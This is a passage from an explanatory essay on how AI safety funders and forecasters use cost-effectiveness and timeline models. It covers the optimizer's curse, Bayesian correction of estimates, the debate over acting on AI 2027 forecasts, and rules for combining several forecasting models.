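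The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, turned this approach into a model. In his baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones values a life at about $10 million, the figure American agencies use. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years.

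| One change to the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Extinction risk 0.5% / 2% | 8.3 / 23.2 |
| Removable share 20% / 80% | 5.9 / 20.8 |
| Share of removable risk that a year's GDP removes, 20% / 80% | 7.2 / 12.5 |
| Value of a life $5m / $15m | 8.3 / 20.2 |
| Risk arrives in 5 / 20 years | 16.9 / 10.2 |
| Value on one future generation | 29.5 |

The result is less robust than it looks from the earlier answers, which are all at least 5%. When Jones varies the inputs together in 10 million simulations, the average is 8.1%, about half the baseline, although most of the ranges are centred on the baseline values. In 33% of the simulations, the best amount to spend is zero.

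The two tests differ because the inputs multiply. In Jones's model, spending is worthless from the first dollar if, roughly,

effectiveness × years × value at risk < 1

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would remove, and the value at risk is what people would pay to remove that risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. Halving any one of the extinction risk, the removable share or the effectiveness leaves the product above 1. Halving all three lowers it to 3/8, and the best level of spending falls to zero. A sensitivity analysis that changes one input at a time would miss that case.

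Agencies have evidence for the value of a life, but Jones had none for the range he chose for effectiveness, 0 to 99%. His equation also assumes that safety spending can't increase the risk, a possibility Rethink Priorities allows for. Allowing for it would lower the effectiveness and increase the number of simulations in which the best amount to spend is zero.

Even so, Jones's model gives good support to the conclusion that society probably spends too little on AI safety. In 65% of the simulations, the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP. For the United States, that is around $290 billion a year, while Coefficient Giving plans to spend about $1 billion in 2026. The conclusion holds whether the right figure is 2% or 20%. But the model treats all safety spending as the same, so it can't help a funder choose between grants, and the return on a typical grant may be far below the return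 on the best ones.

### When to spend

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) ask how quickly funders should spend their money. They imagine a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety and can save it or spend it on research or on influence over AI companies and governments. Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is, and the chance that advanced AI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve. They use a computer to search for the spending schedule that makes a good outcome most likely.

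The table shows roughly what share of its capital the funder should spend each year until 2030. Actual funders were spending an estimated 3% at most.

| Difficulty of making AI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem favors faster spending if AI is due by 2030, but more saving if it is due in 2040 or 2050. This is probably because of the S-curve. Spending achieves little at the flat bottom of the curve, so a funder with time can let its capital grow until it has enough to reach the steep part.

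Most of the other sensitivity results go in the expected direction. The funder should spend faster if it discounts the future more or if returns diminish less, and more slowly if its capital grows less. Cook and Corlouer were puzzled that spending should be faster both when research gets cheaper as it accumulates and when it gets more expensive. In a later version that varies nearly all the inputs at once, the best constant rate is 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage plan is about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. This version no longer supports rates near 35%. It still supports the conclusion that funders were spending too slowly, though that is based on few samples.

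The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". The first input to prove wrong was one of the better-documented ones. Cook counted $32.3 billion as available to effective altruism, the movement that then funded much of AI safety. Of this, $17 billion was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after publication. Cook had estimated that the movement's capital had grown 21% a year since 2015. Without Bankman-Fried's fortune, it had grown about 6% a year, and slower growth is a reason to spend more slowly.

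Two assumptions matter more to today's funders. The model leaves out safety research that the funder doesn't pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also takes the arrival date as given, so it can't value a grant meant to slow AI down.

Cook's follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (2022), estimates the value of a better forecast. By the model's measure, a funder who was nearly certain of a medium timeline does 40% better if it learns that the timeline is short and changes its spending to match. A correction in the other direction gains 20%. Forecasts since then have moved towards the earliest column of the table. If the rest of the model is right, it now supports fast spending more strongly than it did in 2022.

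### What funders use

Funders say they use estimates like these but don't rely on them alone. Coefficient Giving says that within each cause it looks for the grants with the highest expected impact per dollar. Its methods vary with the kind of work, and it describes the estimates as "never exact". Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it published a guide called *How we use back-of-the-envelope calculations in our grantmaking*, but it files the guide under global health and wellbeing, where results are easier to measure.

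Longview Philanthropy helps people give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. In the discussion that Trazzi started, one of its advisers wrote in September 2025 that Longview does use cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from that of GiveWell, the charity evaluator known for detailed public calculations about global health. Claire Zabel, who has worked at GiveWell and now works on AI safety at Coefficient Giving, gave a personal view of why such calculations are less useful for AI. GiveWell can rely on studies that took eight years, whereas a line of safety research can go out of fashion in a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. Comparing safety work with global health also requires a position on population ethics and the size of the future, as Thorstad's example shows.

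Manifund's Austin Chen added that large funders have little reason to publish their calculations, because they will get their money anyway and publishing exposes them to criticism. Without those calculations, outsiders can't check how much a number influenced a grant, or whether the funder allowed for the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to turn out worse than its estimate.

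Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, suggested in the same discussion that analysts publish conditional estimates, such as the effect of an extra million dollars for a project under given assumptions about AI. Such estimates would suit the evidence better than a single ranking. For example, CAIS could use its models to produce one ranking for readers who expect AI to automate research by 2028 and another for those who expect it in the 2040s. A donor could then see which grants rank highly in both.

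## Should a decision follow the model's number?

A funder who has estimated the value of several grants will usually want to fund the one with the highest estimate. That grant will probably do less good than estimated, even if none of the estimates is biased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006.

Suppose each estimate equals the grant's true value plus a random error that averages zero. Then the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true value of any grant on the list, including the one it belongs to. This is because the highest estimate is never lower than the estimate for the grant that is really the best, which on average equals that grant's true value, and no other grant is worth more. If errors can change which grant ranks first, the highest estimate is, on average, higher than the true value of its grant.

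Suppose three grants are equally good and the errors in their estimates have a standard deviation (a measure of their typical size) of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by 0.85 on average. Tripling the errors raises this excess to 2.5, and comparing 30 equal grants instead of three raises it from 0.85 to about 2. Real differences between the grants reduce the excess, because which grant comes first then depends less on error. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) puts it at 0.54 when the three true values are 1 apart and 0.21 when they are 2 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in its simulation.

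Noisy estimates also displace precise ones at the top of a ranking. Suppose ten grants are all worth 1, and the funder estimates five of them with an error of 0.5 and the other five, which are more speculative, with an error of 3. A speculative grant will rank first about 93% of the time, and when it does, its estimate will average nearly 5.

### Correcting the estimates

The remedy is to combine each estimate with what the funder would have expected before making it, which statisticians call a prior. If the prior and the errors both follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the corrected value is

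m + (V − m) × τ² / (τ² + s²)

where V is the estimate, s is the standard deviation of its error, and m and τ are the mean and standard deviation of the prior. The fraction is close to 1 for a precise estimate and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

For example, a prior might have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A grant with an estimate of 10 and an error of 3 then keeps 1/(1 + 9), or a tenth, of its lead over the average, so its corrected value is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. A grant with an estimate of 3 and an error of 0.5 keeps 1/(1 + 0.25), or four fifths, of its lead, so its corrected value is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6. The grant with the lower estimate is therefore the better choice. If the prior is right, the grants a funder chooses by corrected value will, on average, be worth that value.

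But the prior may be wrong. This table changes only τ, which is how much grants of this kind differ in true value.

| τ | Estimate of 10, error of 3 | Estimate of 3, error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

Above 1.5, the speculative grant is the better choice again. David Barry found a similar sensitivity in a comment on GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally* (2011). The published estimate for treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, was about $100 per life saved, which Barry assumed was in the top 5% of charities. Under that assumption, a typical charity needs $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, but only $260 if they span a factor of ten.

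A funder can sometimes get the prior from the list itself. The variance of the estimates (the standard deviation squared) is τ² from differences between grants plus s² from errors, so subtracting s² leaves τ². Smith and Winkler's paper uses a hierarchical analysis, which builds on this idea, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, 2026) reports that a related correction reduced bias more than existing methods did at Meta, even when its assumptions were substantially wrong.

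Mudd designed that correction for systems that produce results in bulk. An AI safety funder has few grants with known outcomes, so it has to guess how large its errors are. Suppose a list of estimates has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3.2. The correction reduces an estimate of 10 to 2.1 if the errors have a standard deviation of 3, but only to 4.5 if their standard deviation is 2.5.

The formula also treats the errors as independent. In the Center for AI Safety's models, the estimates for all the student programmes depend heavily on the same discount rate, so a mistake in that rate raises or lowers them together relative to the estimates for the prizes and workshops. Correcting each estimate separately does not remove this shared error.

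Ranking grants by intuition doesn't avoid the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) points out that informal comparisons also involve uncertainty, possible bias and something like optimization.

### How much weight a big number deserves

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2011 post against multiplying rough guesses together and giving wherever the product is highest. Dario Amodei worked out the mathematics for him. Karnofsky objected that donors who do this treat a wild guess like a careful measurement. Their method would rank a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. The website BeerAdvocate avoided this problem by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66, its overall average, to every beer. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score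 3.97 and the second 4.70.

He also thinks that donors who discount their estimates rarely discount them enough. Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims that an action is worth X, with an error as large as X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1), or roughly 1/X when X is large, so a claimed value of 10 is corrected to about 0.1 and one of 1,000 to about 0.001. A donor who instead assumes a 99.99% chance that the action is worthless would value it at 0.0001 × X, which anyone can make as large as they like by claiming a larger X.

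In the comments, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting but objected to using a normal distribution for such cases, which makes exceptional values practically impossible. Suppose instead that one project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest are worth 1, and that a rough method gives an estimate of 1,000 to half of the exceptional projects and 1% of the ordinary ones. A project with that estimate then has about a 5% chance of being exceptional, and its expected value is 49. Whether a very high estimate deserves attention therefore depends on how common exceptional projects are, and nobody has counted them in AI safety.

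Karnofsky never claimed that the correction rules out such projects. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* criticized his posts at length, and he replied that he agreed with its title. He wrote that the possibility of a vast gain neither disqualifies a grant nor shows that it is a good one.

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) attributes disagreement over whether to follow a model's number to two styles of reasoning. Sequence thinking uses a single model, with a best guess at each step, and accepts whatever conclusion follows. Cluster thinking considers a decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar projects, and limits the weight given to any uncertain perspective.

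His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research towards space colonization. The sequence thinker halves the vaccination estimate twice to allow for weak evidence and poor management, then cuts the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which divides it by 8,000. These adjustments favour vaccination by a factor of 2,000, but the space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times larger, as it easily could be if the calculation counts future generations. The cluster thinker treats the same calculation as one uncertain point in favour of the space charity and chooses vaccination for its better record and expert support. The cluster thinker gives a claim that one cause is 100,000 times better than another no more weight than an equally uncertain claim that it is ten times better.

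Robert Wiblin replied that such a limit can also shut out true information. If astronomers found that the universe was 10²² times larger than they had thought, a cluster thinker who had already given space colonization the maximum score for potential impact would not change the decision. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often, but in the cases where the most is at stake, so it may improve the typical result while worsening the average. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, added that a speculative risk of a nuclear meltdown should be able to outweigh several confident objections about rudeness or company policy.

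Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking worsens the average outcome. He gave the example of a drunk person whose calculation recommends jumping from a height. That person should distrust the whole calculation rather than discount its result, because they would choose the discount with the same impaired judgement.

Beckstead also found a problem in the formula that Karnofsky proposed in GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*. If one model gives a value of 1,000 with an error of 10 and another gives 10,000 with an error of 100, the formula combines them into 1,089. But if exactly one model is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the expected value is 5,500.

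Limiting a number's influence on a decision makes most sense when the number is large because somebody guessed a large input. The Center for AI Safety's social event ranked first because of one such guess, so a funder can reasonably treat its ranking as only weak evidence for funding it. Wiblin's astronomers, by contrast, had measured the universe, and it would be a mistake to ignore a measurement because it is large.

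Karnofsky recommends sequence thinking for exploring a question and cluster thinking for the final choice. Cluster thinking is harder for others to check. Helen Toner observed that someone who offers a new argument each time one is refuted may be weighing many perspectives or may be rationalizing, and Karnofsky admitted he often mistakes one for the other.

### When the argument itself is wrong

A calculation can also fail as a whole. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If A means that the argument is sound and X is the outcome, the full probability is

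P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The expert's calculation supplies only P(X | A), the chance of X if the argument is sound.

The possibility that a calculation is flawed matters most when the calculated chance is tiny. Suppose a physicist calculates that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster, and that one such calculation in 1,000 has a serious flaw. Even if the chance of disaster is only 1 in 1,000 when the calculation is flawed, the total chance is about one in a million, or 1,000 times the physicist's figure.

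The same formula applies to AI forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model gave a chance of less than 4% to the speed-up its makers later inferred. If they had assumed a 30% chance that the model was wrong, and a 25% chance of that speed-up if it was, the combined probability would have been 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 10%. The same assumptions would lower a model output of 40% only to 35.5%.

Karnofsky also objected to this approach. He argued that a 90% chance that an argument is flawed may be far too low for an extravagant claim, even though it looks cautious. This is a dispute about the formula's inputs, since the formula is a rule of probability. A donor can meet the objection by assigning a higher chance of error to more extravagant claims. But P(X | not A), the probability of X if the argument is flawed, still has to come from outside the model, either from judgement or from a different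 model.

### Acting on a flawed forecast

titotal's 2025 critique of the AI 2027 timelines model led to a dispute about whether anyone should act on such a model at all. As a physicist, titotal wants a model to have a strong conceptual basis or to pass tests against data before people base decisions on it, and thinks this one did neither. titotal considers rough models useful as intellectual exercises, but had seen people make life decisions because of AI 2027. The critique offers no rival forecast, on the grounds that one would only make people overconfident. It recommends plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty, and advises against actions that could "blow up in your face" if the forecast is badly wrong.

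The AI Futures Project replied that the alternative to a model is intuition alone, and that intuition with a model is better. Lifland gives the example of law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a career. One person might put the chance of AGI arriving during the course at 10% and decide to go anyway. Someone who refuses to give a number still has to decide, and implicitly assumes that AGI is far away if they dismiss it as too speculative, or that it could be near if they avoid commitments like law school.

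Lifland also thinks "extreme uncertainty" is too vague to act on. If it means that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, there is a 1% chance that it arrives in the next ten. If it means giving at least some weight to the views of AI company leaders, who often expect AGI soon, the chance is much higher and the best plan is different.

The AI Futures Project agrees with titotal on many points. It also recommends robust plans and warns against actions that could backfire badly. It never asked people to trust its model completely, and it liked titotal's demonstration that many curves fit the same data. But it adds that a robust plan must also work if AGI comes soon. titotal's own curves give this some support, since five of the six reach both forecasters' thresholds by 2035.

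Lifland is right that refusing to give a number doesn't avoid the choice. But errors in the number matter only if they could change the decision. Suppose someone would take a job in AI safety only if the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was above 40%. They would have taken the job based on the original model's estimate of about 55%, but not based on the corrected estimate of about 30%, so they would have been right to ask for better evidence before leaving their current job. The errors would have made no difference to someone with a threshold of 10% or 80%.

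The AI Futures Project compares its scenario to military wargames about an invasion of Taiwan, which help planners prepare even though nobody can predict the war. This is a good argument for using the scenario to find weaknesses in a plan. It is a weaker argument for the timelines model, because a wargame can be useful without a probability or a date.

### How formulas and judges have performed

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas, on outcomes such as success in training and return to prison. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies from medicine and psychology, William Grove and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than human judges on average. Formulas were clearly more accurate in 63 studies and judges in 8, with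 little difference in the other 65. More experienced judges did no better against the formulas, and judges did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from interviews.

In studies like these, researchers can usually build the formula from past cases with known outcomes and test it on similar new ones, but forecasters have no past cases of AI automating AI research. Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that a formula can beat expert judges even if its weights aren't fitted to data, as long as it includes the right variables and gives each the right sign. This is encouraging for a modeller who is unsure of the inputs, but not for one who may have left out an important cause.

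Unaided judgement about AI has a poor record too. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from subject experts and from superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting contests. Its 2025 review compared those predictions with four AI results: three on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one at the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

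The AI 2027 scenario erred in the other direction, predicting faster change than has occurred. It was written almost three years after the tournament, when much more of the trend was visible, so the comparison doesn't establish that models forecast better than judgement. But it counts against treating experts' intuitions as the cautious choice, since a funder who relied on them in 2022 would have prepared for much slower progress than occurred.

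### Allowing for unknown errors

Meehl accepted that a person should sometimes overrule a formula. If a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, someone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore it. Lifland had a similar reason for raising the estimated chance of a fast takeoff, because he knew what the model left out. Undiscovered errors are harder to adjust for, because nobody knows whether they make the estimate too high or too low.

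Lifland has usually forecast later dates than the model. When AI 2027 came out, the model's median for a superhuman coder was December 2028, and his own was at least a year later. In August 2026 he still thought that this adjustment had been right. His next adjustment, in December 2025, delayed his median for the automated coder by about a year and a half. It looks worse in light of his later forecasts, because by April 2026 his median was slightly earlier than the date the model had given before he adjusted it. In August he again chose a later date than the model's, but he adjusted less because the new model had been tested more.

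The August model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Ord and colleagues' formula gives the same results if the model has an 80% chance of being sound and, if it isn't, the chance of an automated coder is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Halstead gave no such breakdown, so others can't tell whether they disagree with him about how likely the model is to be sound or about the chance of an automated coder if it isn't.

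Like Lifland, Halstead expected unknown problems to cause delays. Large projects often meet unforeseen obstacles, but the biggest surprise of 2026 for these forecasters was how fast AI was improving. In December 2025, Kokotajlo widened the range on both sides, which required no view about the direction of the error. Halstead's adjustment of ten percentage points for 2030 would change a funder's decision only if the funder's threshold lies between 60% and 70%.

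## Does combining several models give a safer answer?

A forecaster can combine the outputs of several different models instead of correcting one model by hand, as Halstead did. Statisticians call such a set of models an ensemble. The forecaster needs a rule for combining the outputs, and different rules can give quite different answers.

If three models put the chance of an event at 2%, 30% and 60%, the simplest way to combine them is to average the probabilities, which gives 31% with equal weights. A forecaster who can tell which models are better can give those more weight. The main alternative is to average the log-odds. An event's odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio.

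| | Probability | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2% | 0.02 | −3.89 |
| Second model | 30% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Third model | 60% | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| Average of the log-odds | 19% | 0.24 | −1.44 |

A funder who acts when the chance is at least 25% would act under the first rule but not under the second.

Most of the gap between the two averages comes from the 2% forecast. If that forecast were 0.1% instead, the plain average would fall only from 31% to 30%, but the log-odds average would fall from 19% to 8%. If it were zero, the log-odds average would also be zero, whatever the other models gave.

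### When each average is right

The plain average is correct if exactly one model is right and each is equally likely to be right. In that case, the average follows from the same rule of probability as Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments.

Averaging log-odds makes more sense when the forecasts summarize evidence, as *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) explains. Evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't doubles a forecaster's odds, which adds 0.69 to their log-odds. If the forecaster started at 50%, their log-odds are the sum of all the evidence they have seen, so averaging several people's log-odds averages their evidence. Averaging is still a compromise. If three forecasters all started at 50% and then saw entirely separate evidence, their log-odds should be added, and forecasts of 2%, 30% and 60% would combine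 to 1.3%. Averaging the log-odds gives 19% and averaging the probabilities gives 31%, so the right answer depends on how the forecasts are related.

Log-odds averaging is also convenient because the result is the same whether a forecaster updates on new evidence before or after averaging, as *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes. When the new evidence is twice as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, the log-odds average rises from 19% to 32% either way. The plain average rises to 42% if the forecaster updates the three forecasts first, and to 47% if they update the average. The two plain averages agree only if the forecaster also shifts weight towards the models that made the new evidence more likely.

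The plain average is also more consistent in that merging outcomes doesn't change its answer, as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) points out. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an example with two forecasts for three outcomes, one of 60%, 36% and 4% and the other of 75%, 5% and 20%. If the outcomes are that AI arrives in the 2020s, in the 2030s, or after the 2030s, the log-odds method gives the 2020s a 75% chance. Merging the last two outcomes into "after the 2020s" before combining the forecasts lowers this to 68%. The plain average is 67.5% in both cases.

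Timelines models are mostly rival accounts of how AI progress works, so the plain average of their results is usually easier to defend. Its drawback for planning is that it can be a figure none of the models predicts. In the AI Futures Model, a 60-day waiting period delays superintelligence by about four months, while in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues it has no effect. Neither model predicts the average of two months, though it is the right figure for an expected value.

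### Weights from the data

Bayesian model averaging sets the weights using data. The forecaster gives each model a prior probability of being true, multiplies it by the probability the model gave to the observed data, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, explain that this is the best method if one of the models is true. If none is, the method eventually puts all the weight on the model closest to the truth.

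Bayesian model averaging can put nearly all the weight on one wrong model. In an invented example, a coin lands heads half the time, but the only two models available put the chance of heads at 30% and 72%. If 500 tosses produce 250 heads, the averaging favours the 30% model by 27,000 to 1, because 30% is slightly closer to the truth, and the combined forecast is 30%. If the same coin produces 260 heads, the weights favour the 72% model by about 2,200 to 1. A fair coin gives 260 or more heads in about one in five sets of 500 tosses.

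*Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support* (2023) reports the same behaviour in real statistical work. Bayesian model averaging too readily puts nearly all the weight on one model, even when several predict about equally well, and a new dataset can change which model that is.

More data makes this worse. After 20 tosses with 10 heads, the weights in the coin example are still 60% and 40%, and the combined forecast is 47%, which is closer to the truth than either model. In line with this result, *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) quotes the statistician Edward George, who defended the method by arguing that an average can beat any single chosen model even if all the candidates are wrong, because a mixture can come close to a truth that no candidate contains. The mixture loses this advantage once nearly all the weight is on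 one model.

With little data, the weights in a Bayesian average depend heavily on arbitrary choices. Yao and colleagues give the example of an input that probably lies between −1 and 1. If the modeller widens the input's prior from a bell curve with standard deviation 10 to one with standard deviation 100, the estimate hardly changes, but the model's weight relative to a rival falls by a factor of about ten. If the two models started level, its weight would drop from 50% to 9%. Both of titotal's accelerating curves fitted the 11 available time-horizon measurements about equally well, so a Bayesian average of them would have depended mainly on the priors and on choices like this one.

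Yao and colleagues recommend stacking instead. Stacking leaves out each observation in turn, predicts it using models fitted to the rest, and chooses the weights that give the best combined predictions. For the coin with 250 heads, it would give the models weights of about 52% and 48%, for a combined forecast of 50%. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for combining statistical models written by a language model, since there is no reason to expect any of those models to be true.

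Stacking needs many observed outcomes, and nobody has observed the arrival of an automated coder. Weighting timelines models by how well they predict next quarter's time horizons may not distinguish between them, because an exponential and a superexponential curve can predict nearly the same horizons for that quarter and still give arrival dates years apart. The weights for AI forecasts are therefore mostly a matter of judgement.

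### Spread within models and between them

An ensemble also reveals a kind of uncertainty that a single model leaves out. If the weights add up to 1, then

total variance = average variance within the models + variance of the models' means

Suppose three equally weighted models forecast the arrival of some AI milestone. Their mean dates are 2028, 2031 and 2040, and their standard deviations are 2, 3 and 5 years. The average variance within the models is (4 + 9 + 25)/3, or 12.7. The mean of the three dates is 2033, so the variance between them is (25 + 4 + 49)/3, or 26. The combined forecast has a variance of 38.7 and therefore a standard deviation of 6.2 years. Two thirds of that variance comes from differences between the models' mean dates. A forecaster who used only the first model would report a standard deviation of 2 years.

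The second term covers only the models somebody has included. If all three leave out the same cause, the total is too small.

### Three methods inside one model

The AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecast is the most developed attempt to combine methods for forecasting AI. It combines dates based on time horizons, revenue and coding uplift, with each of the three forecasters choosing their own weights. The project says they give uplift the most weight, partly because its growth is closer to exponential. Time horizons are easier to measure, while revenue is a less direct measure of coding ability.

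After some adjustments by hand, Lifland and colleagues reached these dates for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecast chances of arrival by January 2030 are just under 90%, 60% and 50%. Their plain average is about 66% and their log-odds average is about 69%, so the choice between them hardly matters here. It matters most when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

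Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer, independently". He had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they implied, and he took the agreement as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because two of the methods give similar dates without using the time horizon that an automated coder would need, which was one of the most disputed inputs in the earlier model.

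But the three methods differ only in how they estimate the level of ability at which AI becomes an automated coder. They all use the same growth model to estimate when AI will reach that level. The AI Futures Project measures ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best AI scored 161 in August and the top score was rising by 15 points a year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the three methods put the required level at 181, 184 and 187 points. At 15 points a year, AI would reach those levels in 16, 18 and 21 months. If growth slowed to half that rate, it would take 32, 37 and 42 months. The three dates forecast in August would have been within five months of each other, and all of them would have been far too early.

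All three methods also use the same projections of computing power and staff, which the group had not updated since December 2025. Halstead expected more investment than those projections assume. None of the methods treats training data as a separate limit on progress, and Lifland guesses that including it would make the dates somewhat later.

The guesses used as inputs are not independent of one another. Someone who already expects an automated coder in about two years may find inputs more plausible if they imply that timeline, even without doing the calculation. Staff surveys at Anthropic suggested that the gain from AI coding tools doubles about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own inputs for uplift.

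A standard formula shows how much shared errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If each of n estimates has a typical error of s, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, the typical error of their average is

s × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

| Correlation between errors | Error of the average, 3 estimates | Error of the average, 30 estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58s | 0.18s |
| 0.5 | 0.82s | 0.72s |
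| 0.8 | 0.93s | 0.90s |

Nobody knows how correlated the errors of the three AI methods are. If the correlation is 0.8, averaging the methods removes only 7% of the error, and adding 27 more methods of the same kind would remove another 3%.

### What AI models inherit from one another

The history that AI Futures Project gives and Kwa's list of differences show that the best-known AI models mostly build on one another, so models from different organizations are less independent than a funder might hope.

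| Model | Shared with earlier models | New |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's biological anchors, 2020 | Basing the requirement for advanced AI on the brain | Computing power needed to train a brain-like AI, adjusted for better algorithms |
| Davidson's takeoff model, 2023 | Cotra's kind of requirement, and effective compute | AI automates research tasks, while software ideas get harder to find |
| GATE, 2025 | The same kind of requirement, and task-by-task automation | Investment and the wider economy |
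| AI Futures Model, 2025 | Effective compute, automation and diminishing returns to research | Requirement taken from time horizons, and a separate treatment of research taste |
| Kwa's model, 2026 | A simplified version of the AI Futures Model | Fewer inputs, no time horizons and no separate research taste |

Kwa, writing for METR, concluded that the AI Futures Model's results are fairly robust to simplification. He also expects any reasonable timelines model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or somebody deliberately slows it. His own model supports this somewhat, because it omits time horizons and still gives a date in the early 2030s. But he reached his conclusion by trying variations on the AI Futures Model. He took many of his inputs from other timelines models, and his figures for computing power after 2030 approximate those in the AI Futures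 Model.

Every model in the table assumes that effective compute largely determines what AI can do. The AI Futures Project itself now says that treating training compute as a single number that determines ability seems "increasingly fraught". Averaging all five models would not account for that doubt.

### Ensembles with a record

In epidemiology, forecasters can check combined forecasts against what happened. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from more than 90 research groups and combined them, at first by averaging and later by taking the median. Estee Cramer and colleagues (2022) compared the combined forecasts of deaths from April 2020 to October 2021 with those of 27 individual models. The combined forecasts were the most consistently accurate. Only about two thirds of the individual models beat a naive baseline in which the coming weeks resembled the latest one.

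Evan Ray and colleagues (2023) tested whether the Hub should give more weight to groups with better records. They found that the unweighted median was a good choice, because groups that had done well often did worse later. Weighting could help if some groups consistently forecast well. Forecasters of AI automation have much less of a record, which is a reason to keep their weights fairly equal.

The Hub's models have also failed together. Velma Lopez and colleagues (2024) examined 24 teams' 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases and found that ensembles again did best overall. But as cases surged in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, the true number fell inside the forecasts' 95% ranges less than half the time. Averaging can't correct a forecast when most of the models miss the same turning point, and an intelligence explosion would be a turning point of this kind.

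Climate science has studied shared ancestry among models more thoroughly than any other field. In 2008 Thomas Reichler and Junsu Kim found that the average of many climate models matched the observed climate better than any single model did. In 2011 Christopher Pennell and Reichler estimated from the errors of 24 models that they held only as much independent information as about 8. Even models from different research centres had similar errors. By the formula above, an average correlation of only 0.09 is enough to make 24 models equivalent to 8 independent ones. Peter Kuma and colleagues (2023) then traced the code of 167 climate models and grouped them into 12 main families. They proposed weighting families rather than individual models, so that a model doesn't count several times because other groups copied its code.

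If a forecaster did the same for AI, the AI Futures Model and Kwa's model would share one family's weight, and the compute-only equations of Whitfill and colleagues would get more weight than if every model counted equally.

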